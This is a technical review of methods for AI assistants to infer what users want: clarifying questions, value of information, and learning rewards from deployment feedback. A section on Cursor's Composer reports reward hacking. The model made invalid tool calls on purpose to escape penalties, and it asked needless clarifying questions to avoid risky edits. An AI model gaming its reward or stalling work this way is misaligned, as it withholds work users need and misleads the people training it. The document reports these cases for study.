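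The inference is easier in the block world than it would be in an office. The player can look at the blueprint at any time, every block is either right or wrong, and the researchers know the exact reward function for every house. They also had a collection of typical goals to train on. For a chat assistant, they suggested treating messages as actions, with one language model playing the user and another judging the result. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user, so that the assistant would benefit from finding bugs the user had missed. The paper outlines this plan but does not carry it out.

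### When is a question worth asking?

Language models offer a different way to handle a huge set of goals, because they can describe likely ones in words. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduced REVOIR, a procedure that an existing language model can follow without further training. After each message, the model proposes a small set of hypotheses about the user's intent, five in one experiment. It then scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation and scales the scores to add up to 1. These weights replace the exact belief. REVOIR does not use the model's word probabilities as weights, because typos and text length can distort them.

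The model can drop hypotheses or add new ones as the conversation continues. This helps when the user's true goal is missing from the list, but only if the model eventually generates that goal.

REVOIR then estimates the *value of information*, an idea from 1960s decision theory. The value of a question is the improvement it can be expected to bring to the assistant's next decision:

value of information = expected reward of the best action after the answer − expected reward of the best action now

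A fact can be important and still have no value in this sense. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sweet maker choosing a blend of ingredients using outdated price records. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so an assistant choosing the blend gains nothing by asking about it. Correcting the price of maltose does change the best blend, so that price is worth asking about.

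REVOIR also takes account of what the user might say after the assistant acts. It compares two quantities:

value of asking = expected reward after the answer − cost of the question and answer

value of acting = expected reward now + P(correction) × (expected reward after the correction − cost of the correction)

The assistant asks only if asking has a higher value than acting. Suppose "clean up this file" means "fix the formatting" with weight 0.6 and "restructure the code" with weight 0.4. The right edit is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Asking a question reveals the intent but subtracts 0.2 for the user's time and annoyance.

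If the assistant has only one chance, its best option without asking is to fix the formatting, for an expected reward of 0.6. Asking first gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it should ask. Now suppose the user can correct a wrong edit, and each correction lowers the reward by 0.3. Acting at once then gives an expected reward of 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.88, so the assistant should act without asking. A correction lowers the reward more than a question does, but the user needs one only 40% of the time, so the average reduction is 0.12.

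The second answer assumes that the user will notice the mistake and say what was wrong. Tang and colleagues tested this in 79 sessions in which 19 people gave planning assistants information about the day's operations. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. If the same rate applied to the clean-up, and an unhelpful reply still reduced the user's reward by 0.3, acting would be worth only 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.57 − 0.3) = 0.708, and the assistant should ask first. With these numbers, acting first is better only if more than 80% of corrections succeed. The edit must also be reversible. If restructuring destroys the only record of an old experiment, a correction cannot restore the full reward.

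In practice, REVOIR estimates all of these quantities with a language model. For each of five candidate questions, it predicts the answer that a user with each intent would give and estimates how good the resulting action would be. It sets the chance of a correction to 1 minus the largest weight, which is 0.4 in the example. It plans only one exchange ahead, so it can undervalue a question whose answer is useful mainly because it leads to a better second question.

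### How REVOIR performed

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", for example, has a different answer for each version of the film. A language model simulated a user who had one meaning in mind, and a second model scored the final answer from 0 to 1.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and the larger of two Llama models from Meta, REVOIR gave better answers than ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. With the smaller Llama model, REVOIR mainly reduced the effort required. When users could correct the answer, one setting of REVOIR scored 0.569 with 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation, while ReAct scored 0.568 with 5.1. A version that kept asking until it was sufficiently certain needed 11.9 and scored 0.541. When users could not correct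 the answer, a method that took a vote among 20 ReAct samples scored best with the smaller model, but it used more than three times as much text as any REVOIR setting.

Of the methods tested with the small model, REVOIR was also the only one that relied on corrections to save effort. In the setting above, it asked 5.2 questions when its answer was final. When the user could reply to the answer, it asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections.

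Extra reasoning was no substitute for this calculation. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort, ReAct asked for fewer clarifications, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the question.

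A model can sometimes avoid choosing between asking and guessing by answering several interpretations of a question at once. With more than minimal reasoning, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat every interactive method this way, for example by covering four versions of the Santa film. The scoring did not penalise long answers. This strategy is reasonable for factual questions but poor for editing files, since few users want four edited copies.

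The second benchmark, ADAPT, involves cooking tasks in a simulated household with more than 230 objects. The user has a hidden set of preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. These are the results for users whose preferences had not appeared in training or as examples:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
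| Model trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR did about as well as an assistant that always asked, while asking a tenth as many questions. Much of this depended on how it stored its belief. When each hypothesis was a complete set of preferences, REVOIR without examples satisfied only 33% to 36% of the preferences, no better than ReAct. The results in the table come from a version that kept a separate probability for each preference. As with the separate block positions in Minecraft, this makes the list short enough to store, because thirty yes-or-no preferences need only 30 probabilities instead of one for each of about a billion combinations. But the assistant can no longer represent that people who avoid milk may also avoid butter, unless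 the language model makes the connection when it updates the two probabilities.

REVOIR cannot yet plan questions and physical actions together, so it had to ask all its questions before it started to cook. It therefore loses one of the main advantages claimed for assistance games, being able to start on the parts of a job that do not depend on the answers.

Both tests also used simulated users. For the question-answering test, nine human annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether an answer would satisfy the user, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real users may therefore accept some answers that the simulated user would have corrected, including wrong ones. In a further test, the simulated user declined a fifth of the requests for clarification with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers with both Llama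 models when the first answer was final.

Dong, Hu and colleagues independently developed a similar method in *Value of Information* (2026). In four areas, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask a question, by up to 1.36 points of utility where questions were heavily penalized.

### Training a model to ask

REVOIR calculates the value of each question as it runs. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to ask valuable questions without explicitly calculating their value. The paper focuses on image generation, where requests nearly always leave out details that the user cares about.

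They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details, hid up to 15 of them and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. After the conversation, the assistant wrote a prompt for an image generator, and its reward was the share of the hidden details that the prompt included.

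This reward captures the value of every question without scoring each one separately. Suppose the assistant can recover 15% of the hidden details from the request alone, and three questions raise this to 30%, 35% and 60%. The gains of 15, 5 and 25 points add up to 45, the difference between the final and initial shares. Since the initial share is fixed, a policy that maximises the final share also maximises the total value of its questions. It can also learn to ask the second question, which gains little by itself, if that question makes the third one possible.

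They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 290 descriptions. In each round of training, the model held 32 conversations about the same request, and the update favoured conversations that recovered more details than the group average. Details the model could guess from the request tended to appear in all 32, so they had little effect on the comparison.

When the assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail, training raised its recovery of those details from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could ask no questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the original 14.8%, so the improvement came from asking rather than from better guessing. When the trained model could decide for itself when to stop asking, it stopped too early and recovered less. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience, expecting it to ask its most valuable questions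 first, but it did no better with impatient users than the other version.

They then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Every participant used both the original and the trained model. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions on average instead of 4.9, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their final descriptions and images also moved closer to the target. The gain in image similarity was small with both models, but about twice as large with the trained one (0.016 compared with 0.0085, on a scale where 1 means identical).

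The trained model asked fewer questions, but its questions and the answers it received were longer, and the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267. A designer who counted only questions would miss this extra reading and writing.

The study shows that a model can learn from simulated users to ask questions that help real ones. As with the Minecraft blueprint, though, participants had a fixed target they could look at throughout. The researchers measured how closely the result matched the photograph, not whether anyone was happier with it, and they point out that real users' preferences are often uncertain or still forming.

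### Was the research programme a dead end?

Lawrence Chan worked on a version of assistance games in which users are still finding out what they like, as an intern at Berkeley in 2017. Years later, Chan concluded that such models had been too hard to apply directly to large AI systems and complicated settings, and had not been very fruitful as theory either. By 2022 developers had settled on reward modelling, which is much cruder because nobody acts alongside the assistant while it learns. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan writes that the setting of the internship paper may have been too simple to be interesting, and that even a small application to real human data would have made the paper much stronger.

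AssistanceZero is a partial answer to this criticism, because it handled a vast set of goals and real people found the result useful. But the network was trained for a single block-building game with a known reward function, and nobody has a comparable function for email or programming. The result shows that complicated assistance games are not hopeless, but it doesn't show that the method works for large models.

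REVOIR uses large models and takes its definition of the problem from assistance games. To make this practical, it treats the user as a fixed program, considers a few hypotheses and looks only one exchange ahead, which gives up most of the exact solution. The image study is further from assistance games. Its model keeps no explicit belief, and the study builds mainly on older research into preference elicitation and interfaces that share control with the user. Its success supports the idea of valuing questions by their consequences, but only part of that success can be credited to assistance games. On this evidence, Chan was right that the full formalism is hard to apply directly to large models, and it has been more useful as a standard for judging approximations.

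The claim that the theory was unfruitful now looks weaker. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have since shown what efficient learning can and cannot achieve in repeated assistance games. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found a class of games that a robot can solve exactly after seeing one human action.

Their example is a robot and a person who take turns adding blocks to one of two shapes. At one point, the first shape needs a block at the side, while the second could equally well take one at the side or on top. If the person adds one at the side, a literal robot reasons that someone building the second shape would have done so half the time. Its belief in the first shape therefore rises from b to at most 2b / (1 + b), however rational it assumes the person to be. If b was 0.3, the new belief is at most about 0.46, so the robot still considers the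 second shape more likely and finishes it, even if the person wants the first. A pragmatic robot expects a person who wanted the second shape to have signalled this by putting the block on top, so it takes a block at the side as a clear sign of the first. For this class of games, one round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies without planning over future beliefs. However, the experiment used only this toy task and had no human participants.

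A study by Tang and colleagues also gives direct evidence that the practical problem remains unsolved. They gave four leading language models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff, in which only a simulated operator knew some of the facts. Each fact that changed the best plan could have a decoy, a similar-sounding fact that did not. For instance, one vehicle's early return affected the routes, while a second vehicle's made no difference. The models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of the tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when the models received all the facts at the start. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the decoys, so their questions targeted the facts that mattered only slightly better than if they had ignored how the facts would affect the plan.

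The same study shows that a simulated user can distort a test. After a wrong plan, an ordinary language model acting as the operator left out the correcting fact in only 7% of replies, compared with 43% for people. On 22 tasks, one assistant's first plan was unworkable 48.5% of the time with the simulated operator and 32.9% with people. After corrections, the figures were 6.1% and 7.6%. The simulation therefore made the assistant look worse at asking and slightly better at recovering. Tang and colleagues adjusted their simulated operator to match the human sessions before comparing the four models. REVOIR's results with user corrections lack that safeguard, which matters because its decision to act first depends on how well people correct mistakes.

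*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) aims to help users without inferring their goals. It trains a coding assistant to increase the user's *empowerment*, meaning the user's ability to bring about the changes they want. The training needs only existing text, with no user feedback or learned reward. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted a larger share of them. Such an assistant leaves important decisions to the user, so it can be useful while knowing little about θ. It is less suited to a user who wants to hand over the whole job.

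## How is a reward extracted from the way people use deployed assistants?

A company whose assistant already has users can learn from them instead of simulating them. People doing their own work know what they asked for and why, so their reactions can reveal information about θ that a paid rater doesn't have. But users rarely give explicit feedback on a language model's responses, as Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. Developers therefore have to interpret what users do next, and each interpretation assumes something about the user.

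| Signal | Usual interpretation | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval | People who rate responses resemble people who don't |
| Edit kept | The edit was right | The user checked it and would have removed a bad one |
| Edit undone | The edit was wrong | The user did not simply change plans |
| Request reworded | The assistant misunderstood | The goal is the same as before |
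| Complaint | The response failed | The complaint is fair and concerns this response |
| Next task begun | The response was good enough | The user would have objected to a bad one |
| Conversation abandoned | Satisfaction or defeat | Depends entirely on which one the developer picks |

*The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on rewards for coding agents, describes logs from senior software engineers using a coding assistant in their daily work. A language model labelled 535,737 rounds, each consisting of a user message and the assistant's full response. It counted a new requirement as implicit approval and a restated one as implicit rejection, and it labelled unclear cases neutral. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the signals were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The model also recorded whether the user's verdict was fair, because a user can reject work that followed the instructions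 correctly. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) likewise examined badly written prompts and refusals as possible causes of negative feedback besides poor answers.

Developers disagree on how to treat ambiguous replies. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), the model that labels the feedback counts moving on to the next stage as positive, but is instructed to lean towards negative if a reply sounds neutral. The same neutral reply could therefore count against one assistant and have no effect on another.

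A poor choice of signal can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested chatbot rewards based on whether the user replied and how long the conversation lasted. Human annotators preferred one length-based reward's responses to the baseline's by 12 points. But such rewards tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages, and the reward for getting any reply produced the most controversial ones, possibly because people keep talking when provoked. When the length reward also included a measure of the user's joy, 8.5% of messages were controversial, compared with 17% for the baseline.

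### Rewriting the answer that disappointed

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, developed Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). They started with WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, and used a language model to classify the user messages. About 27% were opening requests, 40% were new requests, 26.5% were retries of the same task with some feedback, such as "make them creative", and 4.8% were retries without feedback. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction.

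The first version of RLHI uses the fresh attempts with feedback. The model rewrites its earlier response to take account of the user's follow-up. If the user of a coding assistant replies "don't rename the functions", the rewrite cleans up the file without renaming them. The two responses form a preference pair, with the rewrite preferred over the original. A language model also condenses the user's past messages into a *persona*, a list of up to five points about how the user likes the assistant to respond.

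Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy to fit the pairs without fitting a reward model first. For each pair it maximises

log σ(β × [g(preferred) − g(rejected)]), where g(y) = log(π(y | x, p) / π_ref(y | x, p))

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, x is the conversation, p is the persona and β is a constant. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with βg in place of the reward, so a response counts as better when training has made it more likely.

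The second version handles requests that have no informative follow-up. The model generates 64 responses, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores each one given the user's persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the training pair. Jin and colleagues did not train Athene-RM-8B on these users' reactions, so its only information about a particular user comes from the persona.

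They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on held-out conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 judged whether each user would prefer the new response to ChatGPT's original one:

| Model | Judged better than ChatGPT's response |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% |
| RLHI, reward model with personas | 51.3% |
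| RLHI, rewrites guided by feedback | 52.0% |

Most of the improvement over the original model therefore did not depend on information about the individual user. The personas mattered more when o3 judged only how well a response suited the user. In those comparisons, the model trained with personas won 61.0% of the time, and the one trained without them won 52.7%. Ten people also compared responses and preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

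RLHI with rewrites relied heavily on a reward model. Jin and colleagues used Athene-RM-8B to discard rewrites that scored below the original and to remove other low-quality pairs. The method gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with this filtering, but only 2.5 without it. Raw user reactions contained too many vague requests and harmful suggestions to be very useful.

Another weakness of the training data was that the users' complaints were about ChatGPT's responses, while the model learned to improve responses from Llama. Jin and colleagues had replaced ChatGPT's responses to avoid training on its output, but they kept the users' messages.

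### Comparing probabilities before and after the reply

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which needs neither rewrites nor a reward model. A language model can often identify what was wrong with its response once it has the user's reply. SDPO trains the model to respond from the start as it would if it had already seen that reply.

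In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the assistant to answer YES or NO. The assistant writes "YES, water is wet." The user objects: "I said YES or NO only." SDPO then takes these steps:

1. It keeps the assistant's response exactly as it was and records the probability that the model gave to each *token*, a word or piece of text.
2. It adds the objection to the original prompt, with a note that this is a future message that should guide the answer.
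3. It calculates how probable each token of the same response would have been with that extra information.
4. It makes tokens more likely if their probability rose and less likely if it fell.

The learning signal for token i, called its *advantage*, is

Aᵢ = log [probability of token i with the reply / probability of token i without it]

Suppose the probability of "YES" is 0.80 without the objection and 0.88 with it. Its advantage is ln(0.88 / 0.80), or about 0.10. The probability of the comma that follows drops from 0.50 to 0.05, because with the objection the model would stop after one word. Its advantage is ln(0.05 / 0.50), or about −2.30. Training then barely changes the probability of "YES" and makes the comma much less likely. A single thumbs-down would have penalised both the correct answer and the unwanted explanation.

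Kleine Buening and colleagues also showed how SDPO relates to a hidden reward. They assumed that users are Boltzmann-rational in choosing their replies and that the model updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. The average advantage of a whole response is then r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where r is the user's reward for response y and Z is a normalising term. They describe this as implicitly maximising the user's reward, but acknowledge that the assumptions are idealised. Even under those assumptions, the advantage matches the reward imperfectly, because Z also depends on the response. If a response made every possible reply equally rewarding, log Z would equal r and the advantage would be zero, however much the user liked the response.

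The main experiment used 14,000 conversations, with about 50,000 replies to learn from, from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general response quality, from 49.3% to 51.9%, and slightly improved its results for instruction following, coding and mathematics, creative writing and knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard prompts in coding and mathematics. The baseline for Qwen3-4B, which was trained to imitate the responses in the logs, cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%. When trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the hard prompts.

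SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. After 200 interactions, a simulated user who liked short, casual explanations preferred the trained model's summaries more than 95% of the time. When this user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. But the same language model simulated the user and judged the summaries, so the test was easier than satisfying a real person.

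*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from another group, reports weaker results for SDPO. It compares SDPO with the group's own method, SLIFT, on a benchmark with simulated feedback. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 49.6 but lowered a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model's score from 49.8 to 48.7. With SLIFT, the two models scored 55.9 and 53.2. SLIFT splits each follow-up into corrections that any valid response would need, optional preferences, and material with no lesson for the original task. Corrections change the model's default behaviour. For preferences, a separately trained component decides each time whether one applies and is still unmet. If a user of the coding assistant writes "you broke the import, and I like shorter names", SLIFT would teach the model to preserve imports for everyone but to shorten names only where that seems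 appropriate.

### Steering with an average correction

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, personalised a model without changing its weights. Their premise is that people intervene to move the assistant towards a response they expect to prefer. In symbols, with R for the user's satisfaction:

average of [R(response after the intervention) − R(response before it)] > 0

This only has to hold on average. A single correction may fail or may concern only one task, but Wang and colleagues assume that such exceptions differ from session to session, while the user's lasting preferences recur.

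A language model represents text internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. For each of a user's past sessions, UPSHIFT subtracts the vector for the first response from the vector for a response after the user's feedback. It then averages these differences. When the user asks something new, UPSHIFT adds a small multiple of the average to the model's internal state as the model writes. If a user keeps asking for missing steps in mathematics, history and cooking, the parts of the differences specific to each subject should largely cancel out, leaving an average that steers the model towards fuller explanations.

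Wang and colleagues built 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles. Each held 60 four-round conversations with Qwen3-8B and another 60 with Qwen3-32B. The researchers then generated responses on ten new topics per user, with and without steering. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the user's profile and chose between the responses without knowing which were steered. These choices determined each method's Elo rating. With Qwen3-8B, the best version of UPSHIFT scored 1605, compared with 1364 without steering. With Qwen3-32B, it scored 1592, compared with 1342. The 241-point gap for Qwen3-8B corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons.

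Wang and colleagues ran two further tests to see where the gain came from. Reversing the direction of the push lowered the ratings by 240 to 282 points in the best version, so the direction mattered. Using a different user's vector lowered them by only 32 to 105 points, depending on the model and settings. Wang and colleagues take this second drop as evidence that the vectors are specific to each user. This is true to a degree, but the drop's smaller size suggests that much of the improvement came from changes that most of the simulated users wanted. Those users' preferences were also partly guessed, since the LinkedIn profiles described jobs and education but not how the person likes questions answered.

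A single vector cannot represent a preference for detail in mathematics and brevity in email. The method also needs access to the model's internal state, so outside developers cannot use it with a model they can only exchange text with.

### With or without a reward model

SDPO and UPSHIFT never build an explicit reward model. RLHI uses an existing one, either to rank responses or to filter rewrites. *The Verification Horizon* argues against fitting a reward model to user reactions, because real intentions are too varied and incomplete for a fixed model to capture, and a stronger policy will exploit the difference between the model and what users want. Its own method raises the probability of work that users approved and lowers that of work they rejected. A model trained this way solved 59.8% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary imitation of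 the logs. In a simpler scheme, leaving all the rejected work out of training made the model worse, since even failed attempts contain useful code.

Training without a reward model still relies on a proxy for what the user wants. In SDPO, that proxy is the model's own interpretation of the user's reply, which determines what it learns. If the model interprets "shorter, please" as a request for fewer facts when the user wanted less praise, training will make the facts less likely.

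Judging these methods is also hard, because most reported gains were scored by a language model. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise responses from real conversations, both with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, a strong language model chose that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Automatic comparisons may therefore understate what feedback contributes. These figures are approximate, because another language model decided whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations.

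Testing with simulated users risks making feedback seem more usable than it is in practice. Li and colleagues judged the first piece of feedback on each task fully usable in 97.0% of simulated cases but only 50.4% of real ones. SDPO's personalisation results and all of UPSHIFT's user tests depend on simulated feedback.

### Training Composer on its users

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has trained its coding model Composer directly on its customers' behaviour. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor normally trains its models in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a computer very realistically, but the person using it is much harder to simulate accurately. Training on real users removes the error that comes from simulating them.

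Cursor releases a version of Composer, and software in the editor records how users respond. The company collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the reactions into rewards and calculates how to adjust the model's weights. It then tests the new version for serious regressions, using a set of tests that includes its own CursorBench. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again. Each cycle takes about five hours.

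The speed keeps the data *on-policy*, meaning that the version being trained is the one that produced the behaviour, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues write that even on-policy data gives a noisy signal and that large batches are needed. Older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In a live comparison with Composer 1.5, Cursor reported these changes:

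| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two also resemble the signals used for training, so they show that Composer got better at producing the reactions Cursor rewards, but they are weaker evidence that the code was better.

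Training also exposed two forms of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward through behaviour that does not serve the user. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so a failure in that example never counted against Composer. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by treating these calls as negative examples.

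The second hack looked more like good behaviour. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Suppose a kept edit earns 1, an undone edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. If the user has a 40% chance of keeping an edit, making it has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking a question is better even if the answer is useless. A calculation like REVOIR's would subtract something for the user's time and credit the question only for improving the next edit. Cursor's reward never made further questions a bad choice, and the rate of editing began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour, but it has not published the new formula.

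Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with, because people who need working code will object, so each hack becomes a bug report. That is plausible for faults that users notice and the company measures. In both cases here, however, Composer gained by moving into situations that the reward counted neither for nor against it. Customers' annoyance could not correct the model until engineers changed how those situations counted.

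### Silence, delay and the next request

Most users leave no usable feedback. Jin and colleagues note that people often end a conversation once they are satisfied, but people also end it when they have given up. SDPO learns nothing from the last response in a conversation, because no reply follows it. The data therefore over-represent people who complain. Suppose 100 users want shorter explanations and 100 want longer ones. If half of the first group say so but only a tenth of the second, the logs contain 50 requests for shorter explanations and 10 for longer ones.

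Chang and colleagues tried to learn preferences from how people read. They recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid participants and used webcams to estimate where they were looking as they read responses to 1,336 questions. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences from 55% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Attention is an ambiguous signal, though, since a reader may linger on a paragraph because it is useful or confusing. Many users would also object to being watched through a webcam.

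Delayed harm is harder to capture. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a user accepts a deletion on Monday and finds on Thursday that it broke another program, the edit has already been counted as a success, and Cursor could have released 14 newer versions by then. An edit can also stay in the code because nobody has read it. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a complete result. That would help catch faults visible on delivery, but not those that appear a week later.

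Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, used purchases as a firmer outcome. They trained an agent on logs from a shopping platform and rewarded it for giving a high rank to the product the customer eventually bought. They describe purchases as reliable but sparse and delayed, which makes it hard to tell which part of a conversation led to the sale, so they added a second stage of training on what customers said during the conversation. They discarded changes of topic and abandoned conversations as uninformative, so the agent learned nothing from customers who left frustrated without saying so. A purchase also can't show whether the customer was satisfied with the product, because it comes before they have used it.

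Finally, a developer can mistake a new task for a complaint. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, used a simple reward in which words such as "incorrect" and "redo" count against the previous response and "thanks" counts in its favour. They reduced the reward when the next message was about a very different subject. SDPO does something similar without a special rule. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the advantages for the email were close to zero.

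Follow-up questions on the same subject are harder to interpret. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples of feedback, a user asked what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, then asked how different social classes there regard it. The researchers interpret the second question as showing what the first answer should have covered. But a good first answer could equally have prompted the second question. Training on that question as a correction would teach the model to answer questions that users haven't asked yet.

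Li and colleagues' method uses a sorting model to compare each part of a user's follow-up with the original task. In one set of real conversations, it found no reliable lesson in about 38% of the parts. With the original task hidden from the sorting model, the Ministral model's average score fell from 53.2 to 50.7. But the sorting model works only from the text. If a user asks for a clean-up and then writes "add tests too", the text doesn't show whether the user wanted tests all along or thought of them after seeing the tidy file.

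## How much can behaviour reveal about what a person wants?

When a user's behaviour has several possible explanations, an assistant can choose between them only by assuming something about the user. Most methods of inferring a reward make five assumptions:

- The human model is right, so people turn their wants into actions in the way the formula describes.
- The true reward is among the candidates that the assistant considers.
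- Users see the outcomes they are judging.
- Users know their own goal.
- The goal stays fixed.

The last two fail for people who are still finding out what they want or whose wants change. The first three can fail even for a user with one clear and constant goal.

### Why the same behaviour fits many rewards

Even a perfect record of what someone does is consistent with many reward functions. In the extreme case, the reward is zero for everything, so every action is equally good and whatever the person does is optimal. As with comparisons, adding a constant to every reward makes no difference, as long as every session has the same length.

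*Reward shaping* is a less obvious case. It adds a payment for entering a situation and a matching charge for leaving it:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, and Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Suppose Φ is 5 while a help page is open and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Opening the page adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. Closing it one step later subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5. The two cancel out, so a person with this extra reward behaves exactly like a person without it.

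The difference matters if an assistant learns the shaped reward and then plans with another discount factor. With γ = 0.5, opening the page still adds 4.5 but closing it subtracts only 2.5. The assistant gains 2 each time it opens and closes a help page, so it has a reason to keep doing so.

Uncertain outcomes similarly make it harder to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. Suppose a script works 80% of the time and crashes otherwise. Someone who values success at 1 and a crash at −1 expects 0.6 from running it. Someone who prefers crashes, valuing success at 0.5 and a crash at 1, also expects 0.6, so both will run the script equally often. On a machine where half of all runs crash, however, the first person expects 0 and the second expects 0.75.

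Watching people in more than one setting therefore helps. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining several environments can reduce this kind of ambiguity.

### A preference or a bias?

More settings do not remove the ambiguity that arises because people make mistakes. Suppose the coding assistant repeatedly offers to restructure a file, with the "accept" button preselected, and a user accepts 73% of the time. The user may want the restructuring, may tend to press whatever is preselected, or both. Let d be how much more the user values accepting than declining, and b the pull of the preselected button. If the chance of accepting is σ(d + b), then 73% means that d + b = 1. Many pairs of numbers fit:

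| Explanation | d | b | Accepts if "accept" is preselected | Accepts if "decline" is preselected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Preference and bias | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| Bias against the user's own wishes | −1 | 2 | 73% | 5% |

A developer could tell these apart by changing which button is preselected, but only by assuming that a user who follows the preselection is making a mistake. A user who wants to go along with whatever the software recommends has no bias, but could behave exactly as in the bottom row.

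*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved a general version of this point. It described a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person's behaviour if p(R) is the policy the person follows.

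For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. So even an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation cannot rule out any reward function.

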